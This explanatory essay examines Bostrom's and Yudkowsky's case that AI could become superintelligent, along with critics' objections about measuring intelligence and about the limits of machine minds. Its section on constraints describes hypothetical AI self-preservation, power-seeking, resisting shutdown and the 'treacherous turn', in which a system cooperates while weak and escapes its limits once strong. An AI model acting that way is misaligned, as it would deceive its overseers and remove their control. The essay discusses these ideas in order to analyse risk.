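# Whether AI could become superintelligent as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue, and what such a system would do

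## What Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean by superintelligence, and what they claim

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the most gifted people at almost every intellectual task. The word could cover biologically enhanced humans, but writers now use it almost entirely for artificial intelligence (AI). Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to shape the debate. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written on the subject since around 2000. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that AI could come to exceed human ability in nearly every area, and that such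 a system would act against human interests unless somebody first finds a reliable way to give it goals that are good for people. Both regard this as an unsolved problem.

### Two definitions

Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. The definition does not specify what the machine is made of or whether it is conscious, and it does not include moral character. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom had listed "general wisdom" among the things a superintelligence would be better at, but he had dropped this by 2014. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes a passage in which Bostrom warns against combining every admirable trait into one concept and says that powerful intelligent systems can exist that are neither good nor reliably wise.

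Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. gapomochi, in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes his figures. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours.) The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter of Bostrom's book that describes these forms, it might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

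A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. A large corporation is the closest existing thing, but AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that it falls short because Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Adding more ordinary minds may also help little with problems that can't be divided.

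A quality superintelligence can do things that humans in practice cannot, without needing to be faster or more numerous. The usual comparison is with other apes. Language and long-range planning let people do things, such as drafting a contract, that neither a million chimpanzees nor one very fast chimpanzee could do. The definition needs the words "in practice" because a person with enough paper and time could, in principle, work through by hand any procedure that a computer can run. Without those words, quality would be hard to distinguish from speed. But somebody who spent ten million years following steps he didn't understand wouldn't have solved the problem in any sense that would help him.

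In blog essays from 2008, Yudkowsky described intelligence as a mind's power to steer the future toward outcomes that it ranks high in its preferences, and he proposed a way to measure that power. He takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that the mind ranks at least as high as the one it brought about, then calculates the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. If one possible outcome in 1,024 is that good or better, the mind has exerted 10 bits of "optimization power". A system could score well on this measure by using enormous resources or by excelling in a single domain, so his full definition of intelligence is efficient optimization across many domains.

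Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gives a plainer definition. It divides the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. A driver who expects a jam on the bridge is predicting, and when she takes the tunnel she is steering. A superintelligence is a machine much better than any human at almost all such work, wherever there is room to do better. Two good drivers will agree about the jam because they are predicting traffic on the same bridge, but their skill doesn't make them choose the same destination.

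The steering account also explains why Yudkowsky and Soares won't say exactly how a superintelligence would win. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a leading chess engine, can be confident of losing even though he can't predict the moves that will beat him (if he could, he would play as well as Stockfish does). The analogy shows that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. It gives weaker support to the claim that a superintelligence would win in the real world, since chess has fixed rules and both sides start with the same pieces.

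### What the word leaves out

Stockfish is superhuman at chess but can do nothing else, so it is not a superintelligence on either definition. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is similarly narrow. Human-level AI would not qualify either, because it would match people across most tasks without greatly exceeding them. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site watson, Bostrom puts present systems close to human level and speaks of superintelligence as still to come.

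The US government uses the term much more loosely. President Donald Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order keeps the old legal definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* gives as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. For now, then, the term covers even an ordinary spam filter and doesn't imply that a system exceeds human ability, though the order also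 asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days.

### Goals and utility functions

Much of the argument concerns what a superintelligence would want. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps with something else. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Acquiring computer chips becomes an instrumental goal for this machine, because it values them only for their help with the calculation.

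Theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Suppose a proof counts 1 and every other outcome counts 0. If the machine has a 30% chance of a proof on its present hardware and a 50% chance with twice as much, then the expected utility is 0.3 if it keeps its present hardware and 0.5 if it doubles it. A shutdown before the proof is complete scores 0. Hardware and survival aren't in the utility function, but they matter to the agent's choice because they affect the probability of a proof.

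This is an idealisation. Engineers do not write such a function into today's language models, and critics of the argument dispute whether real systems resemble the ideal closely enough for conclusions about it to apply to them.

### Six claims

The case that Bostrom and Yudkowsky make breaks down into six claims, though neither of them numbers it this way.

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. People could reach it, perhaps quickly, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement.
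3. Its final goals need not be ours, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).
4. Most goals would give it reasons to survive and to gather power (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. It would not stay passive under the limits that people set for it.
6. People could not stop it.

Claim 1 could be true even if claim 2 is false. Physics may permit a superintelligent machine that nobody ever manages to build, because the difficulty of each further step grows faster than the ability of the researchers, human or artificial. If people do build one but take sixty years, claim 2 would be true except for the word "quickly", and claim 6 would be weaker, since there would be time to find and fix mistakes in less capable systems.

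Claim 3 denies only that intelligence guarantees good goals, so a person can accept it and still expect engineers to give AI good goals. The alarming conclusion also requires that the methods people actually use will tend not to produce good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well, that nobody can read goals off those weights, and that many different goals would produce the same good performance in training. They call it "vanishingly unlikely" that the resulting goals would match human values. This is a claim about present-day engineering, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

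Claim 4 can fail while claim 3 holds if the machine has a goal that no human shares but that takes very little to achieve, such as finishing one calculation by noon and then halting. Claim 5 can fail while claim 4 holds, because a system with a reason to gather power may have a stronger reason to stay within its limits. For example, exceeding them might take too many resources, or its goals might include deferring to the people who run it. Claim 6 fails if the system tries to gain power too early and is defeated.

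Claims 3 to 5 also don't depend on superhuman ability. Even a system much less smart than a person could have goals its makers didn't intend and act against its limits. So experiments on today's AI can be evidence about those three claims, but much weaker evidence about the other three.

The conclusion requires all six claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each one combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). At 95% each, the figure is about 74%. Soares replied to this kind of calculation in a 2022 essay, arguing that a good outcome also needs many things to go right, so the same multiplication can be used to argue that survival is unlikely. Both calculations are valid, but their results depend on probabilities that have to be estimated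 separately.

Critics have divided the argument differently. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* uses a longer list of premises. The last two connect Bostrom's reasoning to practical action and come mostly from the effective altruism community, where Bostrom's book found many of its readers. Fodor thinks the biggest problem is how Bostrom treats the nature of intelligence, a concept used in all six claims.

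### Constraints, and three ways to be passive

A constraint is anything that limits what a system can do. Natural constraints come from physics, computation or missing data. No signal travels faster than light, some problems take more steps than any computer could complete, and reasoning can't recover a measurement that nobody took. Imposed constraints come from people, who can restrict a system's access to the internet, shut it down or retrain it. A shortage of chips is a natural constraint if factories can't make more this year, and an imposed one if the system's owner rations them. The difference is that an owner can change his mind, and a clever enough system might persuade him to. Claim 5 is about imposed constraints.

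A passive system takes no action to change the constraints it is under. There are at least three reasons why it might not.

- An inert system pursues nothing beyond its next output, or nothing at all, so the limits don't get in its way.
- A compliant system does pursue goals and may work hard at them. It leaves the limits alone because it accepts them.
- A waiting system has goals that the limits obstruct, and leaves them alone because an attempt would fail now. Bostrom calls what comes later the treacherous turn: the AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed.

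Suppose a laboratory cuts a system's network access every evening, and for a year the system does nothing about it. The system could be inert, compliant, or waiting for a better chance to resist. The three kinds of system would behave differently only if resistance became more likely to succeed, for instance if an administrator left a password where the system could find it. Neither an inert system nor a compliant one would use the password, though the compliant one might report it. A waiting system would use it unless it suspected a trap, and a very capable one would suspect a trap. This is why a clean record does little to reassure Yudkowsky, and why his critics complain that no record could ever count in an AI's favour.

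One passive system also doesn't settle what would happen in a world with many systems. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira and the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a single "Caesar" that wants to conquer everything. On that framing, claim 5 requires only one system that isn't passive.

### Where the two authors stand now

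Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree on most of this picture but differ in how sure they are of it. Bostrom argued in 2014 that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, was a plausible default outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding.

Bostrom's book sorted possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by whether they would take minutes to days, months to years, or decades or more. He thought superintelligence would probably follow fairly soon after human-level machines. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden leap by a single project. The 2025 book relies less on a sudden leap, since its argument requires only that a machine get far enough ahead, by whatever route.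 Bostrom now sees some luck in how AI has developed. He told watson that steady yearly progress makes the danger easier to take seriously, and that a sudden breakthrough would have left much less time to prepare.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree most about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of large general-purpose AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes their proposal as a treaty with no end date that would also cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. He says they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with genetically engineered geniuses guiding the work.

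Bostrom's own paper asks when to launch superintelligence if the only thing that counts is the interest of people alive today. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

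(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

That figure is high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

In the later models, waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying during the wait. Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99%. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety research moves at a middling pace, because fast research soon ends the need to wait and very slow research means that waiting reduces the risk very little. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before full deployment. He says none of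 this implies a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret programmes and a permanent ban.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. Another objection is that the simple model averages lifespans without regard to who dies, so it would approve a deal in which 97% of people die at once and the other 3% live for 1,400 years (0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40). Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. The figure is the highest risk at which life expectancy still rises under the stated assumptions, and the later models account for most people's refusal to stake their lives on a small chance of a vast lifespan. This reply defends Bostrom better than it defends the figure, which people were always going to repeat without the assumptions.

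Bostrom has not withdrawn the worry he raised in 2014. He told watson that the problem of giving AI the right goals is far from solved and that the risk remains considerable. He calls himself a "fretful optimist" in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. But he now asks a different question. His 2014 book ended by naming the reduction of existential risk as the principal moral priority from an impersonal standpoint, one that counts all the people who might ever live. From that standpoint, extinction is far worse, and a delay of some decades matters very little. Bostrom had planned to work out the best timing from that standpoint as well, but in the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he leaves it to future work, "which might never get done".

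## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale that runs past humans

Yudkowsky has often pictured intelligence as a line running from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to a "village idiot" and, only slightly further on, Einstein. Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar picture. If the human range is as narrow as these pictures show, a machine that reached the bottom of it might soon pass the top and keep going. Some critics say that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, so no single scale runs from mice through people to machines, and "far more intelligent than humans" may not mean anything definite.

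### The objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in an exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. In the latest essay in the exchange, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing instead.

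In a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker says people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and then AI, until they reach a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This second point is a separate argument, because it would limit a mind even if intelligence were a single quantity.

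Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly expected AI to produce many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

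The idea of a single scale owes something to IQ research. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments about *g* had primed people to imagine one scale for every species and machine. But *g* describes differences among people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so it may not apply to something built differently.

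In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose a person and a machine start with equally useful knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the person after 20 hours of practice and the machine after 2,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but by Chollet's definition the person is far more intelligent.

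Chollet's definition allows for superintelligence, since a machine could in principle learn from less experience than people need. The choice of definition does affect which machines qualify, though. Bostrom's counts only performance, so it would include a machine that needed vast amounts of practice to reach the required level. That machine might still do badly in a situation nobody had met before, because it couldn't have practised for it. Yudkowsky's definition includes efficiency, so it is closer to Chollet's.

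### Bigger machines

Alexander first replies that the objection requires more precision than the argument needs. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

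He also faults Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the same discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

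This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's sense of where AI will stall, but it doesn't show that intelligence is one quantity, because many separate abilities can improve at the same time.

Alexander's next reply is that words like "big" and "smart" are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. He draws on *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues pretended to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They might say that size is not one quantity either, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only inches high. It would then be naive to call a machine simply "bigger" than a person. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and people can see that without a theory of size.

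The parody is a good answer to Kelly. One thing can exceed another in every dimension, however many there are, so the number of dimensions can't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. But the ship is an easy case, because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person. A two-mile fishing line is a harder case, because it is much longer than a person but thinner and lighter. The parody doesn't show whether future AI will exceed humans in every dimension, like the ship, or only in some, like the fishing line. Pinker's remark that a mechanism solves some problems and not others is a reason to expect that AI will exceed humans only in some.

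One AI system can contain several mechanisms and pass each problem to the one that suits it, which also partly answers Pinker. A language model that can call on Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does. So a weakness in one mechanism needn't be a weakness in the whole system, if somebody has built another mechanism for that kind of problem and the system uses it when needed.

### What a common factor can show

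Alexander also cites evidence that abilities rise together in machines. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most.

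That single sum accounted for about 80% of the variation in the table. Two further components, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a family of similar models, the main component rose steadily as developers multiplied the computing power used for training. Alexander says the main component explains 80% of the variation on any benchmark, but that figure is for the whole table, and the share can be higher or lower on individual tests.

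This is strong evidence against the idea that each ability in a language model develops on its own. Training a larger model usually improves all its skills, including ones that nobody specifically aimed at. It is also why the research group Epoch AI can usefully combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

It is much weaker evidence that the factor extends far above humans, because abilities that rise together over one range may not do so outside it. If a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 on height, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, one factor, roughly their age, would explain most of the differences. If she extended it to age 60, she would predict people far taller and faster than any who exist. In fact, height stops increasing in the late teens and running speed declines after early adulthood, while vocabulary can keep growing for decades.

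The method also measures only differences between the models in the sample. If every model is equally bad at something, that weakness adds nothing to the variation, so it can't lower the 80%. The same is true of abilities that no benchmark tests.

Alexander also notes that researchers have found *g*-like factors in rats and primates, and he suggests that intelligence across species may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. If so, the intelligence of artificial neural networks might similarly depend on their number of weights. He calls this idea speculative and says his argument doesn't need it. The number of neurons alone would not be enough to explain differences between species, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a human. Nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain heavily involved in movement.

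Alexander agrees that today's AI is better than people at many things and worse at others. He expects this stage to pass, because if AI keeps improving it will eventually overtake people even in its weakest areas. The argument holds if improvement continues in every area and doesn't level off below human level. A model that starts at half the human level in some skill and closes half of the remaining gap each year would improve every year but never reach human level.

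*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a reason why this could happen in some fields. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer automatically checks the model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. This suits mathematics and programming. There is no such check for a good novel or a wise political compromise, and Ord thinks performance may level off there even with unlimited computing power. A steady rise in the common factor therefore doesn't rule out a plateau in the weak fields, and researchers have to examine those fields separately.

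### Why "how much smarter" has no agreed unit

People often describe superintelligence as some multiple of human intelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. "A thousand times smarter" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what to count, as we count the hours a task takes when we compare speed.

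Ord distinguishes two difficulties in measuring intelligence. People don't agree on what intelligence is, so they can't agree on how to rank AI systems by it. Even if they agreed on a ranking, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to it, because a ranking shows only the order of the systems, not how far apart they are.

Chess shows the second difficulty clearly, because everyone agrees on who won. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how their games will go. If one player leads by *d* points, the odds in that player's favour are

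10^(*d*/400) to 1,

counting a draw as half a win for each side. A lead of 400 points therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess engine starts level with a human champion and gains 100 points a year while the champion stays the same.

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds in the engine's favour | Engine's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
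| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the engine's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds rise exponentially, and its expected score rises steeply for the first four years and then hardly changes. Ord points out that writers who contrast the "merely linear" progress of chess engines with exponential progress elsewhere may only be comparing scales, since an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength.

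Dividing the ratings also doesn't show how many times better the engine is. A player rated 2,800 is predicted to beat one rated 1,400 at odds of about 3,000 to 1, although the first rating is only twice the second. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same but lower the ratio of those two ratings from 2 to about 1.6.

The same thing happens with measures of reliability. If a system improves from one mistake in every 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, the average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold at each step, while its success rate rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If it stopped making mistakes altogether, the first measure would be infinite and the second would be 100%. Ord says that the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like the first measure. It measures the length of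 task that an AI can complete. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

So the same AI systems can show accelerating progress on one measure and diminishing returns on another, and anyone who claims either has to say which measure they mean.

### Superiority in each field

Suppose the best humans score 60 in each of mathematics, programming and political judgement, and system A scores 90, 90 and 40. With equal weights, A averages 73 and is ahead of the humans. If political judgement counts for 80% of the total, A averages 50 and is behind. Whether A is "smarter than humans" therefore depends on the weights, and nobody has a neutral way to choose them. Bostrom's definition avoids most of this problem because it requires a machine to be greatly superior to humans in nearly every field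 and doesn't require a total score.

System B scores 90, 90 and 70. It is ahead whatever weight each field gets, and replacing every score with its logarithm wouldn't change that, because B would still come first in each field. So Pinker and Kelly are right about the scale, but "superintelligent" can have a coherent definition even if intelligence is not one quantity and has no unit. They can still argue that machines will continue to resemble System A.

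The definition does need some way to tell when one performer is much better than another within each field. In chess, "greatly exceeds" can mean that the best human almost never wins. In mathematics, it can mean regularly finding proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. Political judgement is much harder to compare, because experts disagree about what a good decision is and the results may take decades to appear. Some fields also have no room for improvement. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat her. Bostrom's "nearly every" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "wherever there is room to do better" both allow for such fields.

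A machine might also be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. An AI that wrote dull novels but far exceeded people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design would not meet it. Its weakness at novels would do little to protect people, just as squirrels' greater skill at finding their own acorns has not stopped people from cutting down the forest.

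## Limits on what any machine mind could do

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument depends on superintelligence being possible. Some people doubt that machines can reach human ability. Others accept that they might, but think machines could not usefully exceed it by much, because skilled people already do about as well as is possible at many important tasks.

### Whether anyone can model a mind

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a four-premise argument from their 2022 book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible.

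1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which consists of a person's body and its surroundings. Such a system never settles into equilibrium, its parts depend on one another, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly and approximately.
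4. The most important human abilities, such as conversation and adapting to new situations, need the whole system, so a partial model can't reproduce them.

Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) makes an earlier version of this argument, based on conversation alone. It argues that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so no program can reproduce it, and that a machine that can't reproduce it doesn't have general intelligence. Language models have since learned to converse fluently. Landgrebe and Smith now class them as partial models that get syntax mostly right, but these systems are much better than the 2019 argument would lead anyone to expect.

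The mathematical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as he loses multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,150, while the typical player has about 52p.

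Developers train an AI to make few errors on a sample of past data. Statistical theory then guarantees few errors on new data, provided that these come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't reveal. On their view, good results in training therefore don't guarantee good performance later.

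Landgrebe and Smith are right that a system that learns from the past has no guarantee of coping with a different future, but that doesn't mean it will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. They accept that the human brain copes with new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. The brain does this without a complete model of the world, and evolution produced the brain without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a further reason to think that no artificial system could cope by using rough models and correcting them as it goes.

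Premise 4 has a similar problem. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a computer's partial imitation of a mind to a weather forecast's partial imitation of the weather. But a forecasting program leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere and still predicts tomorrow's weather better than a person could by looking at the sky. If partial models can beat people at many other tasks too, the argument doesn't rule out a machine that is superhuman at those tasks. It would rule out superiority in nearly every field only if some fields need a complete model.

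Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they face an objection from physics. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, a computer could simulate a brain, and the simulation would be as capable as the original. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the brain's surroundings, which nobody can obtain. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open world.

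The point about particles is the best of these replies, but the obstacle it describes is practical. That obstacle matters much less if thinking depends on how neurons behave overall rather than on every particle in them, as supporters of brain emulation assume. The last reply sets too high a standard for the simulation, because people can't predict an open world either and are still intelligent.

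Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing about a theorem that some supporters of neural networks cite. Under this theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. This proves that a suitable network exists for any fixed task that amounts to computing such a function, but not that training would find it.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores exaggerate what AI can do. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. These faults partly offset each other, since some of the flawed problems rejected correct answers and so lowered the models' scores. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't prove their thesis. But they make a prediction their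 critics can check, that machines will fail on tests whose material is continually renewed and kept out of training.

### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a kind of computation. They claim to prove that nobody could produce human-like thinking by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

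They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program's probability of success must be at least

|*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

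where *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, chance is 1%, and Dr Ingenia needs to do only a little better. Her method doesn't even have to work every time.

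The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program answers every question correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this problem is NP-hard, which means that, on an assumption most computer scientists accept, no method solves every case in a reasonable time. (If the number of steps doubles with each extra bit, 100 bits take about 10³⁰ steps.)

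Suppose Dr Ingenia did have a fast method. She could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, then try the resulting program on new samples. If it clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't after enough attempts, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. She would have quickly solved a problem that has no fast solution, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations.

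Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof starts with data about human behaviour, but the step that uses Perfect-vs-Chance needs a learning method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate. That includes data unlike anything people do, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide patterns. The theorem therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some data, which computer scientists already knew, but not that they all fail on human behaviour.

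Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would also rule out a computer learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, which neural networks did in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average. Photographs have a lot of structure, and a network whose design suits that structure can learn from them. Human behaviour also has structure. For instance, chess players make legal moves.

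One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the task may become easy to learn if the data include their written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and he thinks a better proof that it isn't is conceivable. Such a proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the particular structure in human behaviour.

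Even a sound version of the argument would be about imitating human minds. Stockfish beats every human player without playing like one. Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, allow that AI may match human performance on well-defined tasks but deny that it can do so across the full range of human thought. A machine could therefore be a poor copy of a human mind and still far outperform people at many tasks. Persuasion might be harder because it requires predicting how people will react, but a useful approximation would be enough.

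Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, which is stronger than the claim that it is possible. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find the stronger claim in the writing of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treats the merger of human and machine intelligence as destiny. They describe Bostrom's position as more cautious. He wrote in a 2009 paper that a "posthuman" future depends on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

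### Searle's objection

The American philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book for the *New York Review of Books* in 2014. He argued that computers manipulate symbols according to rules, which isn't enough to understand what the symbols mean. He concluded that a computer has no beliefs or desires, so it can't decide to destroy humanity.

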